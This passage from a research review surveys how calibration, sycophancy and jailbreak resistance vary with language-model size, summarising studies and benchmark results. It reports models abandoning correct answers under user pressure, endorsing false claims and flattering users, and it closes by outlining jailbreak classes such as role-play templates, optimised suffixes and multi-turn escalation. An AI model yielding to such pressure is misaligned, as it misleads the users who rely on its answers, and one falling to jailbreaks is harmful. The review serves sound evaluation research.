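The ECE is 12.5 percentage points, or 0.125. This model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one. Its average confidence (76.5%) is only 8.5 points above its accuracy (68%) because the underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence in the averages but adds to the ECE.

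A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If it has 30% confidence in every answer and gets 30% of them right, its ECE is zero. A model that is always 100% confident and gets 90% right has an ECE of 0.10, although most people would rather use it. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), matches that preference. The first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.10, where lower is better.

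Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that gets 30% of its answers right can overstate its accuracy by as much as 70 percentage points on average, but one that gets 90% right can overstate it by only 10. Since larger models are usually more accurate, their expected calibration error (ECE) can fall with size even if they remain certain of every answer. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

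### Three kinds of confidence

For a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter it picks. Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them.

Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated answers avoids this problem. The evaluator asks the same question many times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 replies name Canberra, the confidence is 70%.

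A model's answer can also include a statement of confidence, such as "I am 80% sure." Users normally see these statements but not the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

### Larger models on multiple-choice tests

Early language models were poorly calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the probabilities that models such as Google's T5 gave to their answers poorly predicted whether those answers were right.

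The best-known evidence that larger models are better calibrated is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and the prompt listed the possible answers by letter. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size in almost all cases, and it fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. The models shared a training recipe, so differences between developers cannot explain the trend.

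The result depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely. It was better at comparing specific answers than at recognising that none of them was right.

Kadavath and colleagues also had the models answer questions in their own words and then judge whether their answers were true. Without examples in the prompt, the models typically gave a probability near 50%. With examples, the judgements were reasonably well calibrated and almost always improved with model size. Models of every size were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from larger models.

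In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the 52B model scored 0.86 at distinguishing new trivia questions it could answer from those it could not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.61 on a story-completion test, but 0.85 once the training included that kind of task. Larger models transferred this skill better, but their confidence on unfamiliar tasks was often badly calibrated.

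### Loss of calibration after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training on a multiple-choice exam. The probabilities the base model gave to options A to D closely matched how often each was right, but the post-trained model's did not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts of these results. Because both versions are the same model, the comparison is evidence about post-training rather than size.

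Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar loss of calibration in their own models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to about 76% but leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The training had therefore mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

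Developers rarely publish the figures that would show whether this has happened. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Larger base models lose their calibration advantage when researchers measure confidence by how often a model's answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question 50 times, with five solved examples in the prompt, and software grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers call a model semantically calibrated if the share of its most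 common answer matches how often that answer is right.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. One exception was the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, which was poorly calibrated when it had to answer school mathematics problems in full sentences. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

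Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining works. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from the most common answer would improve the model's predictions of real text, so pretraining should make that correction. The model can learn this correction only if it can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. This is easy for a short factual question but difficult for a problem that takes several steps, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

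To test this explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted well and poor where it predicted badly, which happened when the models reasoned in writing and when the 0.5B model answered in sentences. The explanation is still partly a conjecture, since they have proved only some of its steps.

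Post-training often made models overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. All three are the same size, so the last stage of training is the likely cause.

Written-out reasoning caused a different kind of miscalibration. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but their confidence, measured as that answer's share of the replies, was lower than its accuracy. If 30 of 50 attempts at each problem reach the right answer, the confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right every time. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but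 they were overconfident on harder, competition-style mathematics.

These results do not contradict the multiple-choice findings, because the tasks and measures of confidence differ. Small models may also have struggled with the lettered format. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depended heavily on how they presented the options, and that solved examples improved it. Nakkiran and colleagues gave every model such examples, which may have removed a difficulty that mainly affected the smaller ones.

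A small model can be as well calibrated as a large one and still be less reliable. Suppose a small model answers each of a set of obscure questions 50 times. Its most common answer to each question appears in 4 of the 50 replies (8%) and is right 8% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet even its most common answers are wrong for 92% of the questions. Someone who asks once sees one fluent answer and no sign that most of the other 49 would have differed.

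### Confidence stated in words

None of these results shows how the confidence that models state in words changes with size. Nakkiran and colleagues left it out of their study. Kadavath and colleagues tried asking models to rate, from 0% to 100%, how confident they were that they could answer a question. They hoped that examples in the prompt would help a lot on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they added a separate numerical output to the models.

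According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probability in models trained to follow instructions. It also changes with the wording of the request. Stated confidence can be wrong either because the model has no internal signal of uncertainty or because it has one and fails to express it. A larger model could improve on only one of these, so well-calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee well-calibrated statements.

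Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it just said is therefore a biased test.

### Entropy over long texts

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a form of calibration that involves no questions or right answers. It compares how improbable two kinds of text are according to the model's own probabilities. For text that the model generates, the average is its entropy. For text that people wrote, it is the log loss. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

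$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat p(Y)\right]$$

The model's distribution over texts is $\hat p$, and the distribution of human writing is $p^*$. Text becomes incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Cao and colleagues tested base models with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed steady or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the text the models generated kept rising. This is another sign of errors compounding in long answers.

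The gap between entropy and log loss scaled roughly as $N^b$, where $N$ is model size. The table gives the approximate values of $b$ and the corresponding change in the gap for a model ten times larger.

| Model families | Exponent for articles and stories | Effect of ten times the size | Exponent for code | Effect of ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | 0 | no change | −0.2 | error falls by 37% |
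| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | error falls by 26% | −0.35 | error falls by 55% |

Cao and colleagues calculate that, with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take $10^{10}$ times as much training data. They suspect that newer model families improve faster because developers now finish pretraining with cleaner, less varied text, but most developers have not published enough detail to check this.

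Their explanation for the slow improvement is that a model goes astray when it produces something it saw only once in training and then has to continue from it. In a simplified setting where the $i$-th most common item appears in proportion to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such an item after $m$ training examples falls as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. For the programs, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the observed value. Three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

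A model can do well on semantic calibration and badly on entropy calibration. Semantic calibration concerns the truth of short answers, while a model that writes fluent falsehoods can have perfect entropy calibration if the entropy of its text matches its log loss on human text. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning reduce entropy, which prevents most of the incoherence in current chatbots. But they also make the model worse at predicting human text, which Cao and colleagues treat as a loss of diversity.

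### Why a calibrated base model must make up facts

Facts that appear only once in training also set a lower limit on how often a calibrated base model hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch on a particular day, which a model cannot infer from anything else. They assume that the training data contains no errors and at most one such fact per document. With at least 99% probability,

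$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents, MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$, and Mis is the model's miscalibration.

The bound builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of training documents contain a fact found nowhere else, about 20% of future documents will contain a fact that the training data lacked. A calibrated model has to produce unfamiliar statements at about that rate. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, so nearly all of its unfamiliar statements will be false.

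Suppose there are a million training documents and 200,000 of them contain a fact that appears once. If miscalibration is 0.02 and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the minimum hallucination rate is

$$0.20 - 0.02 - 0.003 - 0.007 = 0.17$$

or 17% of the statements of this kind that the model generates.

The bound isn't useful for birthdays. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is $300/364$, or 0.82, which makes the minimum negative. The later version by Kalai and colleagues reduces that term to $2/364$ and extends the result to questions and "I don't know" answers. With enough training data, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

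The original bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely to come up than the others. According to *Innovation* (2026), a version of the bound without this assumption rules nothing out once the training set is large enough.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same documents has the same minimum, although it may come closer to it. Added size can still reduce errors caused by limited storage. More training text may not lower the minimum much, because the share of items seen only once often stays about constant as a dataset grows, as Kalai and Vempala note.

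A model that can abstain can still avoid hallucinating despite this bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it lacks the kind of calibration the bound requires because it does not reproduce the distribution of its training text. Post-training can move a language model in the same direction by teaching it to decline some questions. The model's confidence in the answers it still gives can be accurate, since that kind of calibration is different from matching how often statements occur in text.

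In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They first used very simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the one before. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. Language models fine-tuned on invented biographies also tended to hallucinate more as this share rose.

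Deliberately miscalibrating models by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5% of it, cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups. A loss of calibration after further training is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model states more falsehoods.

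## Sycophancy, persuasion and model size

A model can give a correct answer with well-calibrated confidence and still abandon it when the user disagrees. This is one form of sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Different forms need separate tests. A model may echo a user's politics, where no answer is correct, replace a correct answer about a checkable fact with the user's wrong one, or give way only after several rounds of argument. In the early tests, which mostly asked for opinions, larger models were more sycophantic. On factual questions, most newer studies find that larger models yield less, although in some model families they yield more.

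### Matters of opinion

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote tests in which users reveal their views before asking the model for its own. The questions came from philosophy and language-technology surveys and from a political quiz. Sycophancy rose with size in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

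In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM. (The lead author is not the Wei who reran the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.) They measured how often a model's answer matched the user's view, using 1,000 questions from each test. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. When they removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models no longer favoured those answers, so the stated opinions must have caused the agreement.

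Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. Making the model nearly eight times larger caused a smaller increase.

Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for the size trend, but suggested that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. If so, part of the trend reflects reading ability, because a model can only flatter a conservative user if it can identify the answer a conservative would choose. The trend was also not universal at the time, as ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed little sycophancy in preliminary tests.

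Results on opinions also depend on how users present themselves. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same social situations in eight wordings. Some of the situations came from posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by an online community. Models often sided with the user more when the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and less when the prompt asked for an independent judgement. A test with a single wording can therefore miss much of the sycophancy.

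### Preference training as a cause

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. According to *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on human preferences wrongly admitted mistakes when challenged, gave feedback that matched the user's opinions and copied users' errors. Sharma and colleagues traced this to raters who favoured agreeable answers.

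In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning steers the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time on subjects they know, but only 45% of the time when they cannot check the facts and the wrong answer supports their view. They prefer the truth overall, yet the scoring model can learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the rater on subjects that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning will then make the language model agree more often on those subjects.

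Preference training cannot be the whole cause of sycophancy. PaLM models became more sycophantic with size even before post-training, and the instruction tuning that increased sycophancy did not use human comparisons. Wei and colleagues suspect that the instruction data never taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" for behaviour that involves no user opinion. Shah and colleagues had six image-reading models score how well portraits matched written descriptions, and counted a high score as sycophantic if the model cited little visual evidence for it. The rate was 22.3% for the smallest model, which has 450 million parameters, and between 6.0% and 12.0% for the other five, which have 4 to 8 billion. The correlation between this rate and the logarithm of model size is −0.96. Without the smallest model, it is about −0.71, which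 is not statistically significant with five models. The result concerns unsupported praise, so it does not show whether small models yield to users.

### False opinions about facts

Wei and colleagues also wrote 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked instruction-tuned PaLM models whether they agreed. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor endorsed the sums, models of every size tended to switch to agreeing. Being able to recognise the errors did not prevent the larger models from doing this.

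The most detailed evidence on facts comes from *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026), which tested 14 open models, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to large mixture-of-experts models. The 42,608 questions had short, checkable answers and came mostly from trivia and science exams. Each model answered every question with no suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion, and with a wrong one. The suggestions came in 21 wordings, which varied features such as the user's confidence, expertise and source.

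Many earlier studies counted only how often an answer moved toward the user's opinion. Such a count treats a model that accepts a valid correction in the same way as one that gives up a right answer. Seo and colleagues instead calculated four rates. For example,

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{|CI^-|}{|CC^-| + |CI^-|}$$

where the minus sign marks a wrong suggestion, the first letter shows whether the model's original answer was correct (C) or incorrect (I), and the second letter shows the same for its answer after the suggestion. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right without any suggestion. The table shows how the four rates might work out, alongside the study's averages over nine topics.

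| Rate | Original answer | User's suggestion | New answer | Example | Study average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 of 60 (20%) | 19.5% |
| Regression | Right | Right | Wrong | 3 of 60 (5%) | 4.5% |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | Right | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 52.8% |
| Self-correction | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 of 40 (10%) | 9.6% |

In this example, wrong suggestions lower accuracy from 60% to 52%, because the model loses 12 right answers and gains 4. Correct suggestions raise accuracy to 78%.

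The sycophancy rate fell as models grew, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and then levelled off. In most families, larger models were also more likely to accept a correct suggestion, with Mistral AI's models the main exception. Self-correction showed no consistent trend with size. Seo and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at resisting false opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors.

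Self-correction was rare, which is unsurprising because a wrong suggestion gives the model little help in finding the right answer. The rates are also not fully comparable across sizes, because each model's rates cover a different set of questions. Seo and colleagues graded difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer a question. The averages for geography show how much this matters.

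| Reference models that answered correctly | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Self-correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 43.3% | 4.6% |
| One | 32.0% | 57.7% | 10.5% |
| Two | 23.4% | 61.9% | 15.9% |
| All three | 10.7% | 63.7% | 22.9% |

A larger model answers most of the easy questions correctly, so the ones it gets wrong are mainly hard, and models rarely correct themselves on hard questions. Self-correction may therefore improve somewhat with size despite the flat trend. The study may also understate how much size helps a model resist sycophancy, because the questions a larger model gets right include more hard ones, on which models yield more often.

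Some wordings had much more influence than others. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought the answer was, a wrong suggestion cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the claim to an unnamed expert was the next most effective wording, and lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Claiming expertise, authority over the model or disappointment at a wrong answer made almost no difference compared with the alternatives. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" might lead a model to continue a scene instead of answering the question.

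Some of the recorded errors are also debatable. On a question about what kind of animal a water moccasin is, 84% of responses switched from right to wrong after a false suggestion. On such questions, the suggestion counted as wrong sometimes names a broader or narrower category, such as "reptile" or "viper" instead of "snake", and agreeing with it is hardly a serious mistake. Llama 4 Scout wrote most of the wrong suggestions and was also one of the models tested.

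### Wrong hints on hard problems

Chang's *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (January 2026) points the other way. Chang gave OpenAI models school mathematics problems along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-5.1 gave the user's answer eight times and GPT-3.5 never did. Chang calls this inverse scaling and argues that following a wrong hint takes ability, because the model has to find a plausible way to get from its own reasoning to the user's number. On this account, GPT-3.5 could not do this on hard problems.

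Eight failures against none is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.008), but eight answers are weak evidence for a general claim. The models also come from different generations, and OpenAI has not published their sizes. On a broader set of 500 problems, the order was reversed.

| Problems | Model | Prompt says to put a verified result above the hint | Right | Gave the user's wrong answer |
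|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 longest | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 43% | 0% |
| 100 longest | GPT-5.1 | Yes | 76% | 8% |
| 500 broader | GPT-3.5 | No | 20.5% | 68% |
| 500 broader | GPT-4o | No | 44.5% | 44% |
| 500 broader | GPT-5.1 | Yes | 84.2% | 11.4% |

GPT-3.5's zero on the hard problems might come from its instructions rather than from a lack of ability. The prompt for those problems included an instruction to ignore hints that conflicted with the model's own result, which the prompt for the easier problems lacked. Chang's evidence that GPT-3.5 follows hints on easier problems is a rate of 24–32%, but those runs used a controller that checked each answer and made the model try again. The paper also lists a rate of 0% for GPT-3.5 under the same kind of controller and does not explain the difference.

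The eight failures do not fit the explanation well, because GPT-5.1 did not construct a justification for the hint in any of them. Each time, it worked out the correct answer and noted that the hint was wrong, but then gave the hint as its answer. The same pattern could appear if software recorded the last number mentioned in a response as the model's answer.

Still, a very weak model can ignore a hint because it fails to use the information at all, and this should not count as resistance. A fair test therefore needs both correct and wrong hints, to show whether a model can tell them apart.

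### Pressure over several turns

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tests 17 models in five-turn conversations. In debates, the model receives a position to defend, and the user disagrees four times without giving reasons. Other conversations contain a stereotype or a false assumption that the model should challenge, and the user then defends it with anecdotes, claimed evidence or appeals to what other people think. GPT-4o judged each response. The score is the average number of turns a model held the expected position.

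| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |

Larger models do far better than smaller ones in the debates, but only modestly better elsewhere. However, the debates largely test whether a model follows its original instruction to defend a position, which is different from standing by a fact. Most of the gap also disappeared when the prompt had the model reason as a person called Andrew. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 4.02 turns and the 72B model for 4.93.

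Hong and colleagues checked whether the models failed to object to false assumptions because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They took cases in which a model had not objected at the start and asked it directly whether the assumption was true. Depending on the model, 51–75% of the answers correctly said that it was false, so most of these failures were not due to a lack of knowledge.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test that measures both resistance to misleading arguments and openness to correction. The model first answers multiple-choice questions, including 650 from a difficult collection of professional and academic exams. If it answers correctly, the user argues for a wrong option over three turns; if it answers incorrectly, the user argues for the right one. The arguments include simple repetition, statistics, expert opinion and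 emotional appeals.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three misleading turns. Tan and colleagues say it kept its correct stance in 27% of cases, but that percentage is of all questions, including those it got wrong at the start. It kept about 49% of its initially correct answers, which is still a poor result, although the smaller models did worse.

| Model | Right at the start | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a true correction | Difference |
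|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 89.7% | 97.6% | 8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 points |

GPT-4o accepted fewer true corrections than the small models, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in which more capable models become stubborn. The last column suggests a reading more favourable to GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything the user said, true or false, so its openness to correction was of little use. GPT-4o was much better at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones, though far from reliable.

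The content of the arguments also affected the stronger models more. Averaged over these questions and a set on safety, repeating a wrong answer changed 76% of the open models' right answers, and evidence-based arguments changed 74%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rate was 32% with repetition and 41% with evidence. A model that can follow an argument is more exposed to a persuasive false one, even if it changes its answers less often overall. Persuasion can also jailbreak models by getting them to drop refusals.

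### Families in which larger models gave way more

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found an exception. They asked six models yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful, then argued for the wrong answer over four turns. After each turn, they asked the original question again separately, so that a polite reply to the user would not count as a changed answer. Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of answers that changed from right to wrong.

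| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |

On average, the smaller Qwen model resisted manipulation better than the larger one, which is ten times its size. Most of the difference comes from hate speech, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. On general facts, the larger Qwen model did slightly better. In the Llama family, the larger model was more robust in all three subjects, by a wide margin on general facts and only slightly on hate speech.

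The larger Qwen model also improved much more when warned. Huang and colleagues ran a follow-up test on questions where models had given way under at least some conditions. With an ordinary prompt, the 7B model scored 39.2 and the 72B model 33.1. When the prompt told them to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, they scored 41.8 and 59.5. The 72B model could resist when told to, so its weaker result in the main test probably reflects its default behavior.

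In a third pattern, the most persuadable model is in the middle of the size range. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, tested four chat models from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. One model wrote an argument about a propaganda claim while playing an invented character, and another, playing a different character, read it. Five questions before and after the argument measured how far the reader believed the claim. Roy turned each set of answers into a distribution, $P$ before and $Q$ after, and measured the change as

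$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A score of zero means that nothing changed.

The 7B model shifted most. The 14B model hardly shifted when the argument came from another Qwen model, scoring 0.01 or less against the two smallest. Making the persuading model larger had little effect. Roy suggests that mid-sized models can follow a complex argument but lack the stable views needed to resist it. That would also explain why the 1.8B model shifted little, since it may not have understood the arguments.

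Each reader saw only one argument, so this is limited evidence about persuasion over several turns. The score measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a model that moved away from the argument would also count as persuaded. When the arguments came from all nine models in the thesis, the 1.8B model moved even less than the 14B model.

### Why the size trend reversed

The kind of question explains much of the change since the early studies. A simple model has two quantities: $k$, how strongly a model favours its own answer over the user's, and $d$, how strongly the user's statement pulls it the other way. The model switches when

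$$d > k.$$

On matters of opinion, $k$ is often close to zero, so even a weak pull decides the answer, and larger models are better at inferring which answer the user would like. On matters of fact, $k$ tends to grow with knowledge, and larger models have more of it. Seo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across their 14 models, higher accuracy went with a lower sycophancy rate (a correlation of −0.73), and models yielded most on the hardest questions. However, PaLM agreed with users about false sums even though it could recognise the errors, so the pull must have been stronger than its knowledge.

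The strength of that pull depends heavily on training, which changes from one generation to the next. DuET-PD tested three pairs of successive open models of about the same size, and in each pair the newer model gave up right answers more often.

| Older and newer model | Exam questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 95% → 97% | 81% → 94% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, v0.3 | 73% → 83% | 46% → 67% |
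| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 90% | 44% → 75% |

Tan and colleagues suspect that more extensive preference training made the newer models too agreeable, but the developers also changed other things. In *The Granularity Gap*, Gemini improved from version 2.5 to 3.0, so newer models are not always worse.

Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model shows the effect of post-training more clearly. In SYCON Bench's debates, Hong and colleagues measured how often a model that had defended its position in the first turn still defended it after the user's first objection.

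| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 100% |

Post-training made two of the three smallest models much less firm, had little effect on the 14B model, and made the 72B model firmer. Much of the advantage of large chat models in this test may therefore come from how post-training affects models of different sizes. However, the base models seemed firm partly because they tended to repeat themselves from the second turn on. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in how base and post-trained models handled false assumptions.

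Training can also reduce the problem without changing the model's size. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that rewarded it for rejecting false arguments and accepting true ones. On safety questions, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 94% to 14%, and it still accepted 70% of true corrections. On exam questions, the share fell only from 97% to 74%. Training it only to resist lowered that share to 7%, but the model accepted just 14% of true corrections.

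Larger models may benefit more from such training. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion, leaving out claims the model could not judge correctly on its own. The larger models then rejected false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The 8B model began to agree with every false sum, probably because it had only been guessing which claims were true and so could not learn to separate truth from opinion. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast when training models to resist persuasion. Qwen2.5-72B's robustness score rose from 33.1 to 63.1, while the 7B model's rose only from 39.2 to 41.4. But Llama-3.3-70B barely improved, from 13.1 to 13.7, and the much smaller Mistral-7B rose from 35.7 to 79.3.

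## Jailbreaks and model size

Users can argue with a model's refusals as well as its correct answers, and persuasion is one of many ways to jailbreak a model into giving help that it would otherwise refuse. Larger models are usually harder to jailbreak if they have had safety training and the attacker's ability stays the same. Size does not reliably make a model harder to jailbreak without that training. Among the most capable models, the developer's investment in safeguards seems to matter more than general ability.

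### Refusal training and attack success

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in post-training, by fine-tuning them on examples of such requests paired with refusals and by rewarding refusals during preference training. Some also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, add the attacks to the training data with the correct responses, and repeat. Many companies also protect their products with classifiers, separate from the model, that screen its inputs and outputs.

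Attacks fall into a few broad classes. Direct requests use no disguise. Templates wrap the request in a fixed, human-written text, such as a role-play. Suffix attacks append a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that software has optimised to change the model's response. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. Multi-turn attacks start with harmless conversation and gradually approach the forbidden subject.

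The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. The two can differ a lot. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 25 works is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%.

Success also requires a harmful answer, which a weak model may be unable to write. Let $r$ be the share of requests a model refuses and $c$ the share of the remaining requests to which it gives a usable harmful answer. The attack success rate is then

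$$\text{ASR} = (1-r)\,c$$

The invented numbers below show how a medium-sized model can have the worst result even though refusals increase with model size.

| Model | Refuses ($r$) | Able to answer ($c$) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

### Small models that look safe

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They tried 12 kinds of attack, including direct requests, on 70 harmful questions. For 61% of the models, the average attack success rate was above 40%. More than a third of the models tested answered over half of the direct requests.

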